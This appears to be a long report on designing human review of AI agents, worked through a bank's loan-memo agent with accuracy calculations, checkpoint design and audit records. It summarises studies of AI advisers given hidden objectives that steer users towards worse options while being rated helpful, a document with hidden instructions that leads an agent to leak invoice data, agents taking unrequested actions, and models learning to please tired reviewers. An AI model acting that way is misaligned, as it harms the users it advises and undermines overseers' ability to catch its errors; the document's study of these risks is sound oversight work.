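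People who explain a decision without mentioning the agent that advised them aren't necessarily hiding something. An analyst can properly explain why she chose yield per hectare without naming whoever suggested the argument. But a bank can't treat an officer's explanation, her confidence or her sense of having decided for herself as evidence that she weighed the alternatives, because an officer who copied the agent's memo might give the same answers as one who did weigh them.

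Experience may not offer much protection either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI had no reliable effect on how far participants followed the agent. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes two earlier studies with similar results. When 50 professional mammography readers used a computer-aided detection tool, the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers. In the other study, manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. That study involved no AI, so people's poor insight into what influences them is not a new problem.

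### Persuasion, and the limits of the trial

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's autonomy. That is right for any single choice. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's case made no mistake. The trial therefore measures deference but not automation bias. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

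A coin toss decided which option the agent argued for, and most of the analysts would probably have defended the other option if the coin had landed the other way. This could be true even of an analyst who judged the agent's argument well. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusion would change if he had chosen differently. Few of the analysts could have learned that from an agent that argued for only one side.

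The 86% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure their influence. A weaker lean or a clearer task might leave people more independent. Everyone worked on the same fictional task, and no real farm depended on the result. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it is less certain that nobody adjusted the plan after seeing data. However, a 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on such adjustments.

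Agents can also become biased without anyone intending it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* examines cases where a task's framing affects the agent's choice of analysis, and suggests that the effect may shrink when the user signals clearly which analysis is right. A loan officer who writes "check whether we can safely refuse this one" may therefore receive a different memo than a colleague who asks a neutral question would, and then mistake that memo for independent support.

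Another 11 analysts completed the task without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. These 11 had chosen to work without the agent and had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agent caused the improvement. Still, the agent may have prevented many technical mistakes while also settling most of the judgment calls. If so, an organisation could see its error rate fall without noticing that the agent was making most of those calls.

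### When the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 participants, on what happens when following the advice is a mistake. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the advice, which came from the model Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

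In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the later experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for a correct answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one. The table covers the last two experiments, in which the paid groups saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

| Condition | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
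|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge. They were still more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people working alone.

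Payment made participants ask for advice less often and made them more accurate when they had it, though still less accurate than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. They conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to, and that AI changes their willingness to do so. The sums were small, so a loan officer who could lose her job might behave differently.

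Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on advice from other people, in which a person typically moves only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Their experiments had no human adviser, so the comparison is indirect. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, as the lending agent is. The bank should watch for this, because an officer who would have written "the file doesn't support a decision" may stop doing so once every file arrives with a recommendation.

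### When the adviser has a hidden aim

The film questions involved ordinary errors. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested deliberate misdirection in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (PNAS, September 2026). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants considered everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which was best for the scenario. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI adviser.

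Of the three kinds of adviser, one was neutral. The second had a hidden objective in its instructions, which awarded 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one. The third had the same objective and a set of known influence tactics.

The advisers with a hidden objective made the odds that a participant preferred an inferior option about five to eight times as high. If 20% of people had preferred an inferior option at first, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to about 56%. The largest measured shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, so a search for manipulative language in an agent's memos could miss advice of this kind.

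In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A manager who saw a score of 87% would not suspect that the agent was working against its users. However, some participants said, unprompted, that they suspected an ulterior motive.

The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had participants' personality profiles, which a lending agent has no reason to hold. A loan officer can also check a memo against documents. The result is most relevant to agents from suppliers with their own interest in the decision. A company that earned a fee on each approved loan would have a motive to build an agent biased towards approval, and loan officers might well rate the agent highly.

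### When deferring gives better decisions

Following AI advice is usually rational, which is why Marcoccia and colleagues had to engineer wrong advice. These findings therefore don't mean that people should routinely resist an agent's advice. An officer who overrules an agent that is right 96% of the time will usually be wrong, unless she knows or notices something the agent missed.

The effect of a reviewer on accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the agent's recommendations that are correct, *o* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of wrong ones that she corrects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted writing, uses the term underreliance for unnecessary doubt about correct output and overreliance for failing to detect errors. Here the underreliance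 rate is *o* and the overreliance rate is 1 − *c*. The joint accuracy of the agent and the reviewer is

*J* = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose that officers wrongly override 5% of the bank's correct memos and correct 40% of the wrong ones. Then

*J* = 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.928, or 92.8%.

In a week of 1,000 files, the officers correct 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations but overturn 48 good ones. The bank ends up with 72 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if every officer had signed without reading.

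Review improves on the agent alone only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled decisions, which requires

*o* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

With *a* at 96% and *c* at 40%, the limit is about 1.7%, or 16 of the 960 sound memos.

| Correct memos overridden | Wrong memos corrected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 40% | 96.6% |
| 1.7% | 40% | About 96%, the same as the agent alone |
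| 5% | 40% | 92.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 95.2% |

In the last row, officers would catch every error but still make the result worse by overriding 5% of the correct memos, because there are 24 correct memos for every wrong one. As the agent becomes more accurate, officers can override a smaller share of its correct advice before they do net harm. If they catch 40% of errors, that limit is 10% when the agent is 80% accurate and 0.4% when it is 99% accurate.

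Spoiled memos also change the comparison with the bank's old process, which produced 30 wrong decisions a week. The new process produces 40(1 − *c*) + 960*o*, where *c* is the share of errors that officers catch and *o* is the share of sound memos they spoil. If officers catch 40% of errors, 24 remain, so the new process is worse than the old one if they spoil more than six sound memos a week.

An officer can apply the same reasoning to a single file. Before she notices anything unusual, the odds that the memo is wrong are 1 to 24. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should overrule the memo only when she finds evidence at least 24 times as likely to appear when the memo is wrong as when it is sound. A debt that is in the credit report but missing from the memo could easily be that strong, while a vague sense that the applicant is unreliable is much too weak.

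The software's flags change these odds. Of the 200 flagged memos, 28 are wrong, so officers who catch 40% of the wrong memos can override up to 6.5% of the sound ones without net harm. Among the 800 unflagged memos, the limit is 0.6%. Officers therefore do much more good by questioning only the flagged memos than by questioning all 1,000.

### Evidence on joint accuracy

The 5% and 40% are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The combination did better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Decision tasks showed losses, while content-creation tasks did better. The experiments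 predate today's agents, and many used simple classification systems.

Advice from an accurate model may do little to improve people's decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who did not have it, so the physicians could have gained a lot by deferring more often. The model might do less well in practice, though, because the researchers wrote the prompts for its solo attempts, and the written cases already contained relevant facts that a physician would normally have to obtain from the patient.

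That qualification also applies to the bank. The formula treats the officer as someone who reads the memo and sometimes catches mistakes. If she has phoned the employer and learned that the applicant's job ends next month, she has evidence that the agent lacked, and its 96% average accuracy is of very little use in judging that file. The agent may also be less accurate for some types of applicants. If it is right on only 80% of applicants paid by the week, an officer has much more reason to disagree with it on their files.

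Deferring to the agent is easiest to justify when it has all the relevant facts, the bank has measured its accuracy on similar applicants, and the officer has nothing to add. It is hardest to justify for unusual files and for questions where the agent's accuracy has no record. An organisation also has to keep measuring that accuracy. If officers always defer, the bank loses the independent decisions that would show whether the agent is still right 96% of the time. It can replace them by planting known errors among the memos or having officers decide some files without the agent.

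### What accuracy leaves out

Joint accuracy counts every wrong decision equally. Suppose the bank judges that a loan somebody can't repay does five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The officer should then overrule a memo that recommends approval when the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six, rather than one in two. She needs evidence that is about five times as likely to appear in a wrong memo as in a correct one, down from 24 times. More overrides may lower the bank's accuracy but still reduce harm. Somebody has to choose the five-to-one ratio, because testing the agent can't determine it.

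Other choices have no correct answer because they are partly questions of value, such as whether to count overtime, how much debt is too much and how many good applicants to refuse to avoid one default. In the cooperative trial, participants matched the agent on 90% of decisions about whether to weight each farm or each unit of output equally. If officers defer as readily on overtime, the bank's lending policy may come to depend on a leaning in the agent that nobody at the bank chose. A more accurate agent would not fix this, so the bank has to settle such questions in its own rules, and officers need to know when a memo depends on one.

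Legitimacy is harder to judge. One view is that an applicant is entitled to a decision by a person who could have decided otherwise, and who understands the reasons and answers for them. European law's restrictions on solely automated decisions give this view some support. But the 72 wrong decisions in the worked example are 32 more than the agent would have made alone, and a family wrongly refused a loan gains little from knowing that a person made the mistake. Whether human judgment is worth the additional errors depends partly on what the person contributes. An officer who would reconsider a refusal in response to new facts gives the applicant more than one who signs a memo without reading it. This contribution is difficult to establish because, as the cooperative trial showed, people can give good reasons for a decision that was determined by someone else's coin flip.

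Errors also do more damage when decision-makers share them. Suppose that each of five lenders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant. All five will refuse her about once in 100,000 cases. If they all follow the same model, and it misreads her payslip the same way each time, the chance that all five refuse her could be as high as one in ten. Each lender's measured accuracy would be the same in both situations, but in the second, an applicant wrongly refused by one lender may be refused by the others too.

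Models' shared preferences can mislead researchers and governments in a similar way. OBOZ.UA warns that if several teams use models with the same preferences, their findings may look independent when they rest on the same assumptions. A ministry would normally have good reason to trust five studies in favour of a farm programme more than one, but it would have much less reason if all five teams had measured yield per hectare because their agents recommended it. Herdağdelen and colleagues include AI safety research among the work at risk because safety researchers increasingly use agents in their studies.

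## Placing and designing human review

Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative showed that an agent can shape a decision through its choice of methods, before anyone reads its recommendation. The bank therefore has to decide where work will stop for review, what the reviewer will see and how long she will have.

### Where the work should stop

Some checkpoints belong just before a step that the organisation cannot undo or that reaches outsiders. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that approval after a payment or a sent message comes too late, while asking for approval at every click defeats the purpose of delegating. For a travel booking, they would put the checkpoint right before the purchase and show the exact itinerary, the final price and any restrictions. The bank's equivalents are the letter telling the applicant the result and the transfer of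 the money. An officer should sign before the software releases either one. A repeat credit search also needs approval in advance.

Other checkpoints belong where a choice of evidence or method could change the result. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military command, Annett and Giordano (2026) observe that AI tools for intelligence work can narrow the options people see before any human review begins. They propose mandatory checkpoints at set thresholds but do not test the idea.

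The bank could find many of these choices by calculation. Once the agent has extracted the figures, ordinary software can apply the lending rules under each permitted reading. Suppose repayments may take at most 35% of net pay, and an applicant would repay €900 a month. She earns €2,400 without overtime and €2,700 with it. The repayments take 37.5% of the lower figure and 33.3% of the higher one, so the result depends on whether overtime counts. The agent waits for a credit-policy specialist to decide this before it writes its memo. If the repayments were €700, the applicant would pass either way and the agent could continue without waiting.

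If 60 files a week stop at this checkpoint and the specialist spends two minutes on each, the reviews take two hours a week. Applicants also get more consistent treatment than if each officer settled the question alone, and the bank can turn a recurring question into a rule. But the software tests only the choices that somebody has thought to list.

Checks during the work can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants repeatedly confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, corrected that step and had the agent redo the rest. The later someone finds an early error, the more work the agent has to repeat. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, checks along the way reduced completion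 time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

The saving from a halfway check depends on how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on long tasks, whereas 96% of the lending agent's memos are sound. A one-minute check halfway through every file would take officers almost 17 hours a week and prevent at most 40 partial reruns, which use only computing time. So the bank has good reason to limit halfway checks to files that depend on an unsettled choice.

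As with the limits on access, software outside the model should enforce the checkpoints. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design in which developers list the checkpoints in the application's specification, alongside its tools and data sources.

Published descriptions of agents seldom go into this much detail. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted checkpoint placement as clear only if a document described a pause, check or request before a consequential action. A general promise of human involvement counted as partial.

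| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Where checkpoints occur | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

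The counts reflect only public information, and the systems may have controls that their developers did not publish. One person did the main coding, and many of the research papers were about something else. But only one of the 17 other documents made the placement of human review clear, so a bank can't expect to find it in a product's documentation. It should ask the supplier which actions the product stops before, what the reviewer sees, and what happens if nobody answers.

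### Before a step, afterwards or on a signal

Requiring human approval before a step can prevent harm, but it delays the work and takes up reviewers' attention. Review afterwards avoids the delay and suits steps that the organisation can reverse. With escalation, the work continues unless a signal, such as a failed check, triggers human review.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared asking users to approve every action with two ways of asking less often. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and escalated ten to the participant, including all seven that went too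 far. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Total time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Escalation by a model | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | About 40% |

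Rules set in advance did worst because people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

The escalation result matters more to the bank. People who saw only the escalated actions spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw everything, but they did not block more unrequested actions. People usually argue for escalation on the assumption that reviewers will judge each request better if they receive fewer. Yan's task tests this imperfectly, because some participants may have wanted the extra help. For example, 88% of those who approved every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The bank's case is different because leaving a debt out of a loan memo is an error whatever the reviewer prefers.

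Requiring approval for every action also becomes harder to sustain as requests multiply. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness, in which people who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the effects of the action clear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy does not escalate every action, though the study involved no human reviewers.

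The bank can combine all three arrangements. An officer signs every decision before the bank sends a letter or money, and she spends more time on the memos the software flags. Another officer can review a sample of refusals a few days later, while the bank can still reverse them. This review would be less useful for approvals, which are harder to undo.

### Dividing the 100 hours

The software checks flag 200 of the week's 1,000 memos, including 28 of the 40 wrong ones. Suppose that officers catch 30% of errors when they spend three minutes on a memo, 40% at six minutes and 75% at eighteen. The bank would have to replace these assumed rates with its own measurements. Each of the three rows below totals 100 hours of review time.

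| Use of the time | Errors caught in flagged memos | Errors caught in other memos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every memo | 28 × 0.40 = 11.2 | 12 × 0.40 = 4.8 | 16 |
| Eighteen minutes on flagged memos, three on the rest | 28 × 0.75 = 21 | 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 | 24.6 |
| The same split, with flags no better than chance | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 32 × 0.30 = 9.6 | 15.6 |

With useful flags, the split leaves 15.4 wrong memos undetected instead of 24. With useless flags, it loses only 0.4 of a catch a week. More generally, if the flags pick up a share *f* of the wrong memos, officers catch

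40 × [0.75*f* + 0.30(1 − *f*)].

This exceeds 16 when *f* is above about 22%. Flagging a fifth of the memos at random would pick up 20% of the errors, so the software has to do only slightly better than chance.

The assumption about eighteen minutes is less secure. With the current flags, the split beats equal time if officers catch more than 44% of the errors in flagged memos. That is a modest improvement on 40% for three times the effort, but Yan's participants spent 50% longer on each request and showed no improvement.

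Longer reviews could also make officers overturn more sound memos. Giving flagged memos more time catches 8.6 more errors than giving every memo equal time. But 172 of the flagged memos are sound, and if spending eighteen minutes looking for faults leads officers to overturn another 5% of them, they make 8.6 more wrong decisions, which cancels the gain.

The bank could instead spend all 100 hours on flagged memos, at 30 minutes each. Officers would then have to catch 88% of the errors in those memos to match the split, because they would miss all 12 errors in the unflagged ones. They would also stop seeing the kinds of mistakes the software fails to flag.

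### What the reviewer should receive

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the information in an approval request affects the reviewer's decision. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

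Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each of the four displays had 20 reviewers.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
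| The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, with an estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points over the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people using either of the fuller displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

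A bank should not expect the same benefit, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and only 4% of its memos are wrong. If officers behaved like the people with the best display, they would catch about 30 of the 40 errors but reject about 136 sound memos. With the shortest description, they would catch 18 and reject 80. If every rejection reversed the recommendation, the best display would lead to about 146 wrong decisions, compared with 102 for the shortest description. Officers who know that most memos are sound would probably reject far fewer, but because false alarms can outnumber the errors caught, doubt should lead to another check rather than a reversal. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon service that lets a person approve an action, change its details or add missing context. A loan officer similarly needs a button for "obtain the employment contract"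 alongside those for approval and refusal.

For the contents of the file she reviews, the bank can adapt a design from network engineering. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run computer networks, propose that an engineer should review a structured bundle instead of a chat transcript:

*R* = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(*E*))

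Δ is the proposed change, and Pre lists the conditions that must hold before anyone makes it. Checks are the required validations. Canary is a plan to try the change on a small part of the network first, and Rollback specifies when and how to undo the change. Ptrs(*E*) are links into the recorded evidence *E*. A single loan can't be tried on a small scale first, but most of the other parts also apply to loans. The loan version below uses the applicant with €900 in repayments and adds an opposing case and a list of unknowns.

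| Part of the loan bundle | Counterpart in the network bundle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Δ | Refuse the loan |
| Decisive evidence, with links | Ptrs(*E*) | Repayments take 37.5% of net pay, and the limit is 35% (May payslip, credit report, lending rule) |
| Completed checks | Pre and Checks | All documents present; debts match the credit report; the specialist excluded the overtime |
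| What the bank can still undo | Rollback | The bank can reverse a refusal, but the applicant loses her flat on Friday |
| Strongest opposing case | None | With overtime, repayments take 33.3% and the loan passes |
| What is unknown | None | Nobody has asked the employer whether the overtime will continue |

Bilal and colleagues caution that a bundle does not guarantee a good approval, and they have not tested theirs on reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart of that process helped them least in finding errors, while a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped most. The researchers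 then built an improved display, which helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

These were small studies, but they suggest that the bundle should start with the lending rules and the facts that show whether the loan meets them, and put the account of the agent's 20 steps in an appendix. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also want people to see which sources the agent never opened and what it searched for without success. In the loan bundle, that information belongs under "what is unknown".

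### Measures against automatic approval

An officer may sign even a well-designed bundle without thinking about it. Psychologists call measures that interrupt quick acceptance and make a person reason "cognitive forcing functions." In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The forcing functions made others request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or record their own answer before seeing it.

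When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, and people under a forcing measure followed it 48% of the time. The first group answered 8% correctly and the second 27%. People without any AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the measures recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, though, accuracy was about the same, at 57% with the measures and 56% without them. A likely reason, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), is that forcing measures also make people rely less on correct advice. That side effect would do more harm at the bank, because its agent produces 24 sound memos for each wrong one, while the simulated AI was right three times for each mistake.

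**Recording one's own view first.** Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among their three measures, so the result is not specific to recording an answer first. Answering first also does not fully protect people from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed cases and then saw an AI's assessment. On average they moved about halfway towards it, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. A firm first view can also cause errors, because people often discount advice that is far from their own judgment, according to earlier research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence.

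An officer has to read the file to form her own view. At five minutes per file, reading all of them would take 83 of the 100 hours. Reading only the 200 flagged files would take under 17 hours, and the five minutes would fit within the eighteen set aside for each. The software would have to hide the recommendation and the opposing case until she had recorded her view. Even if this catches few extra errors, the bank would have a record of how often the memo changed her mind.

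The evidence for requiring **written reasons** is indirect. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of writing. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts who justified their choices repeated the agent's arguments. The bank should therefore ask for something the officer can't copy from the memo, such as which document she opened and what finding there would have reversed her decision. At two minutes a file, this takes 33 hours for all memos or just under seven hours for the flagged ones.

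**Arguments for both sides.** An opposing case could help an officer who would otherwise read only the agent's reasons, but none of the experiments above tests this directly. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. An officer can easily check "The credit report lists a €250 loan that is missing from the memo" by opening the report, but has no such easy way to check "The applicant's income may prove unstable." A language model can write a fluent objection to all 960 sound memos, so vague objections would waste time and might persuade officers to overturn good decisions.

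**A second reviewer.** Suppose the bank replaces one six-minute review, which catches 40% of errors, with two three-minute reviews by different officers, which each catch 30%. If the two reviews are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the second officer misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, together they catch 44%. If the second misses more than about 86% of them, the two reviews catch fewer errors than the single review. Two officers who read the same misleading memo could easily have that much overlap in what they miss, especially if one can see the other's signature. They should therefore work separately, and the second should start from the source documents. They also need a rule for disagreements, such as obtaining another document before anyone overturns the memo.

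### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that the more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are when it fails. An officer who reads memos all day no longer works out incomes from payslips, and may lose her ability to recognise an unusual file. Mitchell and colleagues think current agents make this worse because they produce long records faster than people can read them, they repeatedly ask for approval, and their displays are organised around the agent's process instead of the judgment the person has to make.

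They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train models on approvals as a sign of success, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The bank could break its own part of the loop by forbidding the supplier to train models on the bank's approvals.

There is good evidence that people oversee agents poorly. Yan's participants allowed between 40% and 60% of the unrequested actions. Seventeen developers interviewed for a study cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It is harder to show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Participants spent about 20 minutes in Hossain's experiment and 11 in Yan's, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Mitchell and colleagues ran no trial and rely on research into earlier automation,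 developers' accounts of their own work, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also cites a study in which software engineers became less engaged as a task went on, but it had only four participants, and losing interest during a task is different from losing a skill.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This reply is weaker for an advisory agent, because its output, such as a loan memo with links to its sources, is more like a search result.

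Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because people need intact judgment to use an explanation and no display can fix exhausting shifts or targets that reward speed. Experiments have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues found far fewer unsafe approvals when people had fuller information, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues improved people's speed and confidence but not their accuracy. Neither experiment followed people through months of work, when Mitchell and colleagues expect tools to fall short.

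The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current law still requires oversight. Those reasons are enough for the bank to keep human oversight for now.

A decline in scrutiny can also be reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time per case while their approval rate stays constant. An officer who goes from six minutes to four may have become careless, or she may have learned where this agent makes mistakes. Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among her cases, would distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend these, but acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

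Mitchell and colleagues' main remedy for lost skill is regular work without the agent. If a full assessment takes 40 minutes, 15 unaided files a week would take ten hours. Taking that time from the review of flagged memos would cut each review from 18 minutes to 15. Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial showing that such practice helps people catch an agent's errors, but the bank could run one by choosing half of its officers at random to decide some files unaided each week and, after six months, comparing how many seeded errors the two groups find.

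## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan, and eleven months later she complains that it counted a debt she had already repaid. The officer who signed the refusal has decided hundreds of applications since then and doesn't remember hers. To answer the complaint, the bank needs an audit trail complete enough to reconstruct the decision.

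### The record of one loan

The applicant is the one whose result depended on whether her overtime counted. Her repayments would have been €900 a month, made up of €597 for the new loan and €303 for a car loan. Her record might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | What the bank stores |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Run begins | Versions of the model, its settings, the prompt, the harness and the lending rules; the officer for whom the agent is working |
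| 09:00:01 | Permissions issued | Read this file, calculate, save a draft; no outside contact |
| 09:00:02 | Documents listed | Copies of the May payslip, the employment contract, yesterday's credit report and a letter from the car lender |
| 09:00:09 | Tool call: open payslip | The request and the full text returned; net pay is €2,400, or €2,700 with overtime |
| 09:00:15 | Tool call: open credit report | The request and the full text returned; a car loan of €70 a week is open |
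| 09:00:21 | Action blocked | The agent requested a web search on the employer; the network refused it |
| 09:00:30 | Calculation | The code, its inputs and its output: 37.5% of net pay, or 33.3% with overtime |
| 10:12 | Specialist's ruling | Exclude the overtime, with her reason |
| 10:13 | Draft memo | "Refuse", with the car loan given as €70 a month |
| 10:13 | Check fails | €70 a week is €303 a month; draft returned and file flagged |
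| 10:14 | Final memo | "Refuse", with the corrected figure |
| 14:05 | Officer opens the file | Each document she opens: the payslip and the car lender's letter |
| 14:10 | Officer's first view | "Approve. Car loan looks settled." |
| 14:10 | Memo shown | The exact version on her screen |
| 14:13 | Decision | "Refuse. Repayments take 37.5% of net pay; the limit is 35%." |
| 14:30 | Letter sent | The text the applicant received |

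Version numbers are useful only if the bank keeps the old versions. It also has to store copies of the documents, not links, because a link to the credit bureau would later open a different report. The blocked search shows that the network limit worked. If the agent keeps requesting web searches, its owner should find out why. The draft shows which mistakes the checks corrected before the officer saw the memo.

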